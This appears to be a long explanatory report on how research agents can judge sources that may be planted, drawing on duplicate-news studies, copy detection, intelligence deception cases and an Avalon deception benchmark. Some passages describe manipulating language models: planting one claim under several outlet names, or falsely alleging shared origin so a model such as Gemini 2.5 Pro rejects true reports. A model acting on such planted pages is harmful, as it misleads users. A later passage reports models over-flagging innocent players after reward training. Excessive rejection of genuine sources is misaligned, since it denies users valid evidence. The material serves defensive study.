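Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often news outlets publish the same text. They searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets and found matches for 37,705 of them, or 18.9 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28 percent of the archive, so many matching articles were missing. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or licensed content.

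The researchers then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as where somebody was born, and attributed reports of them to invented outlets. They showed the reports to four models and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
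|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The experiment measures the effect of repetition, not the models' ability to spot lies, because no model could have known the truth about an invented person and all four accepted true claims at nearly the same rates. Two extra copies had a very large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models the researchers ran on their own computers. Even when phi4 could also answer "unsure", its "true" answers rose from 33 percent for one report to 96 percent for three copies, so the effect was not just due to the models having to choose between true and false.

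Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text swayed models almost as much when it came from one social media user as from two. Here the number of outlets mattered more. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Someone who plants the same text under three outlet names could therefore persuade some models that would resist three copies under one name.

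Adding a note about the common origin did not reliably fix this. Llama 3.2 and phi4 ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted. It accepted a single report 64 percent of the time, and three copies of that report should be about as convincing, but with the note it accepted none. It also rejected all the true claims. When the researchers labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, its acceptance rate fell from 100 to 36 percent, although nothing else in the prompt showed that the reports had a common origin. Falsely telling it that identical copies were independent did not significantly raise its acceptance rate.

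Gemini 2.5 Pro's caution protects it against planted claims but also gives an adversary a way to suppress true ones. Someone who wanted to discredit three genuine reports of a product fault could publish a page alleging that all three came from the same press release. An agent therefore needs to check a claim of shared origin as it would any other claim. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such notes better.

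### Detecting a copy

Suppose an agent finds the 2 percent failure rate for Maker B's heat pumps on the dealer's blog, a trade news site and a buyers' guide. It can look for a common origin in four steps.

The agent begins with the *links and credits*. The buyers' guide links to the trade site, so those two pages count as one source for the figure. The trade site credits "a field trial" without a link. The agent should look for the trial, because if the dealer ran it, all three pages go back to the dealer. This step gives the clearest evidence when it works, but many publishers leave out their sources, and newspapers often cut the news agency's name from a story.

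Dates can show which source could have copied the other. If the dealer posted the figure on 3 March and the trade site published it on 5 March, the trade site may have copied the dealer, but not the reverse. A gap of a few hours or days makes copying more plausible but doesn't prove it. Publishers can change the date on a page, so an archived copy is better evidence than the date the page displays.

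A program measures the *text overlap* between two articles by listing every sequence of five consecutive words in each. It then divides the number of sequences the articles share by the number that appear in either. If one article has 400 sequences, the other has 380 and they share 320, the overlap is 320 / (400 + 380 − 320) ≈ 0.70. Metales and colleagues linked articles with an overlap of 0.6 or above.

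A rewritten article can have almost no overlap of this kind, so the last step looks for *new names, figures and quotations*. A reporter who investigates separately usually finds another witness or another number. The program lists the names, dates, amounts and quotations in each article and calculates

novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

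If the later article has 12 items and 3 are new, its novelty is 0.25. Metales and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. They measured how often the last two tests linked different kinds of article:

| Test | Articles compared | Share linked |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Reprints without the credit, first line and last 30 percent | 92% |
| Text overlap | Rewrites by three language models | 0% |
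| New names and quotations | Rewrites by phi4 | 91% |
| New names and quotations | Rewrites by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| New names and quotations | Journalists' articles that share a source | 17% |
| New names and quotations | Independent reports of the same event | 1% |

Text overlap also produces false matches. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers examined, 27 shared only standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting lines that recur across many articles removed most of these errors. The novelty test compares names rather than statements, so it could treat a contradiction as a copy. For example, "The minister confirmed the sale" and "the minister denied the sale" contain the same items.

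The 17 percent detection rate matters most for a research agent. Journalists who start from a press release usually add names and figures of their own, and the novelty test wrongly counts these additions as separate reporting. In the researchers' set, 63 pairs shared a source and 100 were independent, so a random pair had a 39 percent chance of sharing a source. The test flagged 11 of the pairs that shared a source and 1 of the independent pairs. Of the 151 pairs that passed, 52 still shared a source, so passing the test only lowered the chance from 39 to 34 percent. An agent should record such a pair as "no link found" and keep q well above zero.

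Even a good detector can fail when a lie is copied many times. If it catches each of ten copies 92 percent of the time, and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57. A rule that accepts any claim with two apparently separate sources would then accept more than half of the lies copied ten times. In practice, the misses may cluster. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the novelty test missed at least one rewrite for 15 percent of the articles, compared with the 46 percent expected if misses were independent.

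Metales and colleagues obtained better results by removing detected copies before a model judged the claim, which works even if the model would ignore a note about them. They inserted invented claims into real news articles and gave the model one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57 to 9 percent for reprints, from 67 to 14 percent for rewrites, and from 67 to 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the text-overlap program that detected the copies had also been used to find those reprints in the first place. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied more on repetition.

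### Shared mistakes

Computer scientists met the same problem when they combined databases. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that earlier systems often assumed their sources were independent. In the same year, Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava proposed a way to detect copying from the data alone in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Their method relies mainly on shared mistakes, because two accurate databases will agree on most true entries even if they are independent, but are unlikely to contain the same mistake by chance.

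*Data Fusion* (2015), their later account of the method, describes a Bayesian test that compares the probability of two databases' entries if the databases are independent with the probability if one copied from the other. Suppose that each database gets 10 percent of its entries wrong, and that every entry has ten equally likely wrong values. Two independent databases will give the same wrong value for an entry with probability 0.1 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.001. If one copies 80 percent of its entries from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.080. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 80. A shared correct entry multiplies them by only 1.09, because its probability is 0.81 without copying and 0.882 with it.

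The program has to identify mistakes before it can look for shared ones, but counting votes for the correct value requires an estimate of who copied. It therefore starts with a guess at the correct entries, estimates who copied, then gives copied votes less weight and guesses again.

The wrong weekday in the Niger papers is a mistake of this kind. An analyst who checked both texts against a calendar could have found strong evidence that the CIA's reports and the journalist's documents had a common origin. This would have shown that the documents could not count as separate support for the reports, though not that they were forged, since a genuine document can contain a wrong date.

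*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains that looking for shared mistakes is an ineffective way to detect copying when the copied source is accurate. Comparing pairs of sources can also confuse direct copying with copying from a shared third source. A research agent may have less to compare, because two databases may have thousands of entries in common while two web pages about heat pumps may share only a handful of checkable facts. Unusual mistakes, such as a misspelled engineer's name or a misplaced decimal point, are therefore worth recording.

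### Sources that coordinate without copying

Besides the major, the October 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons used a second source connected with the Iraqi National Congress, a defector who reported that Iraq might be building a new nuclear facility. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA later concluded that he, too, was a fabricator and that the group had directed him. The commission also reports that sources linked to the group had little effect on pre-war assessments. The major and the defector described different facilities, so comparing their words, names or mistakes would not have linked them, but both reports supported the broad conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its forbidden weapons.

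Metales and colleagues simulated a simpler case, in which two sources agree to tell the same lie but write separate articles about it. Removing copies lowered phi4's acceptance of these lies only from 62 to 61 percent. A rule that required two apparently separate sources accepted 99 percent of the lies and 50 percent of the true claims, because half of the true claims had only one source. An adversary who understood the rule could satisfy it by publishing a second article. A later section covers how research agents respond when planted pages agree with one another.

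The calculation for controlled sources shows how little a third or fourth article should then count. Let c be the probability that one coordinator is behind all the reports and will have them assert the claim whether or not it is true. Otherwise the sources are independent, each with a ratio of 9. At c = 0.1, one report has a ratio of 4.8, as before. Two reports have a ratio of

(0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1) = 0.829 / 0.109 ≈ 7.6

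Three reports have a ratio of about 7.5. At this level of suspicion, two reports are weaker evidence than one report from a source that nobody could have controlled, and the third adds nothing.

To do better, an agent needs evidence about who is behind the pages, or evidence the suspected coordinator could not have arranged. Ownership records may show that one company runs three review sites. Several new sites that start praising the same product in the same week may have the same client, even if their articles share no sentences. An agent checking an airline's customer-service number learns almost nothing from a fourth forum post, but can settle the question by looking at the contact page on the airline's own website.

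## Testing for deception and the cost of false alarms

A research agent can rarely find out who paid for a page, so it usually has to judge from the page and its circumstances whether someone is trying to deceive it. US analysts learn a set of questions for making that judgement. The two possible errors are missing a real deception and suspecting a genuine source. In the Second World War, British officers saw signs that the Germans controlled their agents' radios in the Netherlands, but explained them away for about twenty months. In the 1960s, the CIA locked up a Soviet defector for three and a half years because some of its officers were sure he was a plant, and later decided he was genuine.

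### The four checklists

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a US Army school, trains staff to find weaknesses in their own side's plans. Its *Red Team Handbook* gives four short checklists for detecting deception, called MOM, POP, EVE and MOSES. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst.

Suppose the agent comparing heat pump makers finds an article on a site called Arctic Heating Review. The article describes a two-winter trial of 600 heat pumps near Tromsø, on the coast of northern Norway. It reports failure rates of 1 percent for Maker A and 14 percent for Maker C, and lows of −35 °C in both winters.

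| Checklist | Question | Answer for the article |
|---|---|---|
| MOM: motive, opportunity and means | What would a deceiver want? | Maker A and its dealers would sell more heat pumps |
| | How could they deceive the agent? | Anyone can set up a review site, and this one ranks third in the search results |
| POP: past opposition practices | Is there a history of deception? | None known for this site, but companies often publish rankings that they win |
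| | Does this case fit the earlier pattern? | Yes. The site is four months old and all eleven of its articles favour Maker A |
| EVE: evaluation of evidence | How accurate is the source? | It copies the pumps' specifications correctly; nothing else is easy to check |
| | Does it conflict with other sources? | Yes. A consumer group found similar failure rates for both makers, and Tromsø's winters are much milder than −35 °C |
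| MOSES: manipulability of sources | How reliable is the source? | Unknown, so F |
| | Is there reason to think somebody controls it? | Yes. Every article links to the same dealer |

The answers differ in value as evidence. Almost any page about a product benefits someone, so finding a motive is weak evidence of deception. If 95 percent of planted product pages and 80 percent of genuine ones would benefit some company, finding a motive has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.2. If 60 percent of planted pages and 10 percent of genuine ones link to a single dealer, finding such a link has a ratio of 6. An agent that counted suspicious answers would weight the two equally. It could also count the site's missing record twice, because the questions about accuracy and reliability overlap.

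UFMCS recommends the checklists when the stakes are high, when a deceiver would gain a lot, or when the other side has deceived before. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) instead includes deception in the ordinary checks on every source and claim, on the grounds that analysts learn less from a separate review. Its questions for published material suit web pages well: who wrote and published the report, what the author has published before, and what the author's purpose and biases are. For any report from a person, the analyst also asks whether the information is first-, second- or third-hand. Arctic Heating Review attributes its trial to unnamed "engineers", so its figures are second-hand at best.

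If an agent checks for deception only when something seems wrong, it will miss planted pages that look ordinary, but if it checks every page, it will accuse many honest authors. Choosing between these policies requires knowing how often the checklists catch a planted source and how often they wrongly flag a genuine one, but neither figure seems to have been published. Participants at a National Academies workshop on behavioural techniques for intelligence agencies, including ways to detect deception, heard that none of the techniques discussed had undergone a careful field evaluation. Experience may not make up for this lack of evidence. Bruce (2020) quotes Cynthia Grabo, a US specialist in warning of attacks, who thought experts could sometimes be as vulnerable to deception as novices.

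### Why people accept what they expect

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, used experimental psychology to explain why deception so often works. His central claim in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) is that strengthening a belief the target already holds is far easier than changing the target's mind.

Intelligence reports are often ambiguous, and the more ambiguous a report is, the more its reader relies on expectation to interpret it. Reports also arrive a few at a time, and each is too slight to overturn the analyst's view, so the analyst fits it into that view and never reassesses the reports as a whole. Once the analyst has put a judgement in writing, both analyst and agency have a reason to defend it. A deceiver who supports the existing view therefore doesn't need to suppress every contrary report, because the analyst will explain many of them away. In an extreme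 case, British intelligence tried to make the Germans distrust one of its double agents, hoping that the others would then look more genuine. The Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

More suspicion does not necessarily help. Suppose an analyst who expects no attack hears that deception is likely and starts to doubt every report. The less the analyst trusts the evidence, the more they rely on their earlier belief. Reports that conflict with that belief now look false, but if the deceiver is exploiting the belief, those reports are true. A research agent that has already recorded Maker A as reliable could make the same mistake by scrutinizing only the pages that contradict its notes.

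Collecting more material may not help either. Heuer cites experiments in which extra information made people more confident but generally not more accurate. He admits that it is hard to prove a particular bias caused a particular intelligence failure, and most of his evidence comes from laboratories.

His advice on missing evidence is easier to apply. People tend to overlook evidence they haven't been shown, so an analyst should work out what signs a plan would produce, how likely anyone would be to see them, and what to infer if nobody has. A trial of 600 heat pumps should leave traces, such as a technical report or a notice to homeowners. Suppose the agent would find an apparent trace 80 percent of the time if the trial were real and 5 percent of the time if it were invented. Finding nothing is then 0.95 / 0.2 ≈ 4.8 times as likely if the trial is invented as if it is real.

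### Incongruities and Whaley's counts

Barton Whaley, an American historian of deception, thought that careful observers had a better chance. He argued that a deceiver must hide something real and show something false, and that the false thing can never match the real one in every detail. Someone who knows the subject well and checks enough details should therefore find an incongruity. In the forged Niger papers, it was a weekday that did not match its date. In the article on heat pumps, it is the temperature given for Tromsø.

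Honest accounts contain incongruities too. A careless journalist could have confused Tromsø with a colder town inland. The wrong temperature is evidence of deception only to the extent that deceivers make such mistakes more often than honest writers do.

Heuer summarises Whaley's study of 68 strategic surprises and deceptions between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where it was attempted, and 79 percent of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Secrecy was never perfect, and every victim had some warning.

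In ten of Whaley's cases, one side obtained the other's detailed military plans before an attack. The recipients accepted all five fabricated sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they were wrong in nine of the ten cases.

People probably judge leaked plans better than the ten cases suggest. Whaley collected surprises and deceptions, and a commander who believes a genuine leak and prepares is less likely to be surprised, so many correct acceptances may be missing. Deceptions that failed early and left little record may also be missing. The 91 percent success rate covers only the deceptions in Whaley's collection, and the rate for all attempts could be much lower.

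False alarms are also hard to count. Heuer suspects they are common, because historians pay more attention to successful deceptions than to imaginary ones. One known case came in November 1977, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he would visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was most likely a cover for preparations to attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

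### Missing security checks in the Netherlands

In March 1942 German counterintelligence arrested Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that supported resistance in occupied Europe. Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, made him keep transmitting to London. Lauwers was not greatly worried, because SOE had taught its operators to signal capture by leaving out their security check, a deliberate mistake they otherwise put at a set place in every message. He left out his check and misled the Germans about what it was.

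London noticed the omission but carried on. It told Lauwers to expect another agent, and the Germans were waiting when the man landed by parachute. They used captured agents' radios and codes to arrange more drops, and eventually ran more than a dozen radio links with London. The Germans called the operation Englandspiel, the England game. They captured about fifty agents and killed most of them, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp.

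SOE's officers had an innocent explanation for the missing checks. Operators worked in haste and fear, reception was poor, and genuine messages often contained errors. Suppose that a genuine operator forgot the check in one message out of five, and a captured operator always left it out. One missing check would have a likelihood ratio of 5. Ten in a row would have a ratio of almost ten million if the lapses were independent, but they might not be. If one genuine operator in twenty had never learned to use the check, ten omissions would have a ratio of about 20. That would still raise a 5 percent probability of German control to about 51 percent, and SOE should then have stopped the flights until somebody had tested the operator with a personal question.

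Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, noticed that agents in other countries regularly garbled their coding but the Dutch agents hardly ever did. In his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*, he says he concluded that the Dutch agents were encoding their messages without the pressure that agents in hiding were under. His superiors did not act on his suspicions for months.

At the end of August 1943, two of the captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from a prison at Haaren. They reached Switzerland in November and reported what had happened. They were the first genuine witnesses after British officers had accepted false messages for more than a year. But Giskes had already used a captured radio to tell London that the two men had gone over to the Germans. British officers treated them as plants, and the authorities locked them up when they arrived in Britain.

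Giskes ended the game on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, unencrypted message. Some people in the Netherlands later suspected that London had knowingly sacrificed the agents as part of a deception of its own. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry found no evidence for this and blamed British mistakes.

### The defector in the cell

Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the part of the KGB that watched foreigners in the Soviet Union, first offered information to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He defected in February 1964, less than three months after the assassination of President Kennedy. Kennedy's assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, had lived in the Soviet Union, and Nosenko said that he had handled the KGB's file on Oswald and that the KGB had never recruited him.

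Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961, gave the CIA a reason to doubt Nosenko. He warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn. So did officers in the division that handled Soviet cases, who came to see Nosenko as part of a vast deception that protected a traitor inside the CIA. Colleagues who disagreed called this theory the Monster Plot.

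Nosenko also lied. He claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain. He said a telegram had ordered him back to Moscow, and later admitted he had invented it so that the CIA would take him immediately.

In April 1964 the CIA's Soviet division confined Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector it suspected of being a Soviet plant, in a house near Washington. In 1965 it moved him to a windowless concrete cell built for him at a CIA training base in Virginia. He was confined for 1,277 days and interrogated on only 292 of them. He did not confess. The CIA's Office of Security then reviewed the case and concluded in 1968 that he was a genuine defector. The agency later employed him as a consultant.

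An internal CIA report on his treatment rejected the idea that the agency had acted as a single body and named the officers involved. In another part of the inquiry, the CIA tried to establish how much the affair had damaged its other operations against the Soviet Union, but the people it consulted disagreed.

Doubts about Nosenko persisted. In 1979 a U.S. House committee concluded that he had lied about Oswald, and Tennent Bagley, his first case officer, argued until his death that Nosenko was a plant. The committee's finding doesn't settle whether he was a plant, because a genuine defector can also lie to seem more important.

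### Five ways to judge Nosenko

Heuer had taken part in the dispute. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he feared in 1975 that his position on Nosenko would block his promotion in the CIA's operations directorate, and he moved to a unit that developed methods of analysis. In *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), he sorted the arguments on both sides into five approaches.

A *motive* for the KGB to send Nosenko is weak evidence that it did, and one can think of a motive for sending almost any defector. Those who looked for one suggested many, such as protecting a traitor, discrediting Golitsyn, or distancing Moscow from Kennedy's murder. The last also cannot explain why Nosenko approached the CIA seventeen months before the murder.

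Nosenko's accusers relied heavily on anomalies, such as his false rank and the invented telegram. But they had no baseline for comparison, because nobody had subjected a genuine defector to years of hostile questioning and counted the contradictions. Nosenko had been drinking before some of the early meetings, he exaggerated his own importance, and the CIA's notes of those meetings contained errors, so his story could have seemed confused even if he was a genuine defector.

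A *litmus test* checks a source against something the analyst already accepts. Angleton and his allies used Golitsyn's claims as the standard, and counted it against Nosenko wherever the two men disagreed. The test could be no more reliable than Golitsyn's information, part of which was speculation. A research agent would make the same mistake if it rejected a page for contradicting a trusted site that was wrong.

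Nosenko's defenders preferred *cost accounting*, which weighs the harm that a source's information did to the other side. Nosenko had helped the CIA find microphones in the US embassy in Moscow and had given it a lead on an American sergeant who was copying secrets near Paris. His defenders thought that the KGB would never give so much away, so the contradictions had to have an innocent explanation. Believers in the plot replied that the more the KGB had sacrificed, the bigger the deception must be. By that reasoning, no information Nosenko provided could count in his favour. Cost accounting can overstate the harm, though, because the KGB may have assumed that Golitsyn had already given away some of the same secrets.

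The last approach was to make *predictions*. If the plot existed, later defectors and investigations should reveal it or the traitor it protected. They revealed neither, and later KGB defectors said that Nosenko was genuine. This approach and cost accounting persuaded Heuer to accept him. But it took years, some of which Nosenko spent in a cell, and a determined believer in the plot could dismiss each new defector as another plant.

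The two sides used different approaches and mostly ignored each other's arguments. Heuer's 1981 paper had already explained why the suspicion lasted so long. Deception is an attractive explanation because it turns blunders and coincidences into a plan, and once an analyst assumes it, almost any evidence can be made to fit. An agent can guard against this by writing down what evidence would count against deception before it searches. For Arctic Heating Review, a report of the trial on a named university's website would be strong evidence that the trial took place, and searching for one takes seconds. The next section explains how analysts compare deception with other explanations in a matrix.

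### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the pages an agent reads is planted. The agent has a test that flags 90 percent of planted pages and 10 percent of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 pages, it will produce these results:

| | Planted | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged pages, or about 8 percent, are planted. The test catches nine tenths of planted pages and wrongly flags only one tenth of genuine ones, but genuine pages are so much more common that they make up most of the flagged pages. For a report based on 100 pages, the agent should expect to flag about ten genuine pages and one planted page.

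A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. What it means depends on how common planted pages are among those the agent is testing:

| Share of pages that are planted | Share of flagged pages that are planted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% |

Nobody knows what share of web pages are deceptive, and it must vary a great deal by subject. The Dark Sourcery campaign suggests that the share is much higher among forum posts that give an airline's telephone number than among pages on medieval history. This variation supports UFMCS's advice to concentrate on cases where a deceiver has much to gain. An agent can still record the basic facts about every page, as the Defense Intelligence Agency recommends, without treating each oddity as a sign of deception.

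A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the probability of deception from 1 percent to 45 percent. But checklist questions often detect the same thing. Arctic Heating Review praises only Maker A and links to only one dealer. A single commercial arrangement could explain both signs, and an honest site that earns commission from a dealer might show them too.

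The average false alarm rate can also hide a serious bias. Suppose the agent flags 5 percent of the genuine pages that agree with its draft conclusion and 55 percent of those that disagree. If one genuine page in ten disagrees, the overall rate is still 10 percent, but an agent that discards flagged pages will lose more than half of the evidence that could have corrected it. Experimenters should therefore measure false alarms separately for surprising claims. A later section describes a model that rejected genuine software.

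Studying only past failures encourages people to set their alarms too sensitively. Heuer discusses a 1976 study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In each case there were specific signs of an attack, and the victims discounted them because they conflicted with broader assumptions. Ben-Zvi concluded that analysts should give such signs more weight. Heuer objects that the study left out occasions when alarming signs came to nothing and analysts rightly ignored them. A study of five attacks cannot measure how often the same signs appear when no attack follows.

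An adversary can also exploit false alarms. Heuer describes how an enemy could provoke several alerts without attacking, so that the defenders take the next one less seriously. Someone planting web pages could likewise publish many crude fakes until users get used to dismissing an agent's warnings, and then publish a better one.

### Use, discount, check or discard

A probability of 8 percent does not by itself tell the agent what to do with a flagged page. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the page is planted, L the loss from relying on a planted page, and M the loss from discarding a genuine one. The expected costs are

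cost of using the page = p × L

cost of discarding it = (1 − p) × M

Discarding a source has the lower expected loss when p, the chance that it was planted, is greater than M / (L + M). Suppose L, the loss from recommending the wrong heat pump, is 20 units, and M, the loss from discarding a genuine field trial, is 4. The threshold is 4 / 24, or about 17 percent, so the agent should not discard a page with an 8 percent chance of being planted. For an airline's telephone number in a forum post, L might be 200, because the user could lose money to a scammer, and M only 2, because the airline publishes the number itself. The threshold is then 2 / 202, or about 1 percent, so the agent should discard the post even though eleven out of twelve posts with that flag are genuine.

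The agent can also discount the page, which means reporting the claim with its source and a warning but not basing the conclusion on it. Suppose this avoids 80 percent of the loss if the page is planted but gives up 30 percent of the value if it is genuine. In the heat pump example, the expected loss from discounting is 4p + 1.2(1 − p). Another option is to check further, which adds a loss of K. If the check always gives the right answer, the total loss is K.

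| Probability that the page is planted | Cost of using | Cost of discounting | Cost of discarding | Best choice if K = 0.5 | Best choice if K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.26 | 3.92 | Use | Use |
| 0.083 | 1.66 | 1.43 | 3.67 | Check | Discount |
| 0.40 | 8.00 | 2.32 | 2.40 | Check | Check |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 3.72 | 0.40 | Discard | Discard |

When K is low, the agent should check whenever p is between 2.5 and 87.5 percent. When K is high, it should use the page if p is below about 7 percent, discount it from 7 to 29 percent, check it from 29 to 50 percent, and discard it above 50 percent. Most checks on the web have a low K, so an agent should seldom have to discard a page on suspicion alone. Real checks can also be wrong, so the agent should add the expected loss from a check's errors to K.

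The size of the discount follows from the formula for controlled sources. If there is a 0.083 probability that a planter controls the page, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.2 rises to 0.57, instead of the 0.69 it would reach if there were no chance of such control. Discarding the page would leave the claim at 0.2. Heuer warns that people tend not to apply a partial discount. They decide whether a source is reliable, then treat an accepted report as certain and ignore a rejected one.

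### Models as detectors of deceivers

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can tell who is deceiving them in Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. This version has three good players and two evil ones, and only the evil players know who is on which side. In each round, a small team goes on a mission, and an evil member can secretly make it fail. The players then discuss what happened. One good player, the investigator, has to identify the two evil players among the other four.

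The researchers built 250 games. They fixed the roles and mission results, then had language models write the players' dialogue using 37 tactics, which ranged from sharing evidence to telling bold lies. For each round, another model wrote the investigator's reasoning. It had to explain every player's behaviour twice, once assuming the player was good and once assuming the player was evil, and then assign each player a level of suspicion. It also had to work out what the strongest suspects wanted the investigator to believe. The mission results alone identified the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games, so the investigator usually needed the conversation as well.

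The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The model succeeded if it named both evil players and nobody else at the end of the game. Guessing two players at random would succeed about one time in six.

| Model | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
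| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |

With only 25 games, a gap of two is weak evidence that one model is better than another. The trained model also had an advantage because it had learned from games produced by the same procedure. Of 20 games played by people, the best trained version solved only 35 percent, while the untrained model solved 20 percent with the same prompt and 40 percent with another. Training did improve round-by-round results in these games. The best trained version had an F1 score of 0.58 across all rounds, against 0.43 for the untrained model with the same prompt.

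The training also produced a version of the false alarm problem. One set of rewards gave the model partial credit for a list that named the evil players, even if it also named innocent ones. On the human games, models trained by reinforcement learning with these rewards named more players per round than models that had only imitated the example answers. A developer who rewards an agent for catching planted pages, but doesn't penalise it enough for rejecting genuine ones, should expect false alarms too.

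The investigator's task partly resembles judging web pages, since it compares statements with a record of events and considers innocent explanations as well as guilty ones. But an investigator in Avalon can watch the same people for several rounds, while an agent may see only one article by an author. The investigator also knows that exactly two of the four are deceivers. Since every game has deceivers, the test cannot show whether a model would falsely accuse someone in a group of honest players. Saad and colleagues have not tested their detector outside the game.

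The fixed share of deceivers makes the scores look much better than they would on the web. Claude Opus 5.5 failed in seven games. If it named one evil player and one good one in each of them, it caught 43 of the 50 evil players and falsely accused 7 of the 50 good ones, so 86 percent of its accusations were right. If 1 in 100 web pages were planted and it had the same success and error rates, only about 6 percent of its accusations would be right.

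## Weighing competing hypotheses when evidence may be planted

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a written method that intelligence analysts learn for testing rival explanations against the same evidence, much as the investigator in Avalon did. Heuer developed it because he thought most analysts choose the explanation that seems most likely, find that the evidence fits it, and stop looking, without noticing that most of the same evidence also fits other explanations.

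### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer describes the method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. An analyst takes these steps:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a table, or matrix, with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
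4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove items that don't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
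8. State what future events would change the conclusion.

Evidence is diagnostic if it is more probable under some hypotheses than under others. Heuer's example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. If an item is equally probable under two hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't help an analyst choose between them, however well it fits both.

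Heuer also warns analysts not to drop the hypothesis of deception too early. If they see no sign of deception, the hypothesis is unproven but not disproved, since disproving it takes contradictory evidence and a competent deceiver leaves few signs. In 1998 US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that ACH would have made analysts consider that India was hiding its preparations, and ask whether they could expect to see any evidence of them. He made this argument after the tests, so the case illustrates ACH but does not show that it works.

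### Adding deception to the matrix

Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, worried in *Midway Revisited* (2004) that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. They explain that analysts using it may judge how likely a hypothesis is in light of the evidence without asking how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can then mislead them by faking something that usually accompanies a plan but isn't essential to it.

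Their example is a country where inspectors detect krypton gas, which they treat as a by-product of uranium enrichment. (In reality, krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, but the argument is the same.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose the prior probability of a secret enrichment programme is 0.1, and inspectors would detect krypton 90 percent of the time if there were a programme and 50 percent of the time if there were not. Detecting krypton raises the probability of a programme to only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45) ≈ 0.17. The government might also release krypton deliberately to frighten its neighbours.

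This criticism is slightly unfair to Heuer. He told analysts to compare each item across all the hypotheses, and suggested they could write in each cell the probability of seeing the item if that hypothesis were true. A column for pipeline testing would have exposed the problem with krypton. But his eight steps don't explicitly include estimating how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence arrived.

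Stech and Elsässer call their variant ACH-CD, for counter-deception. It differs from ACH in three ways:

- The hypotheses include deception, and one of the authors' programs automatically adds a column for "other".
- For each item, the analyst estimates two probabilities: that it would appear if the hypothesis were true, and that it would appear if the hypothesis were false.
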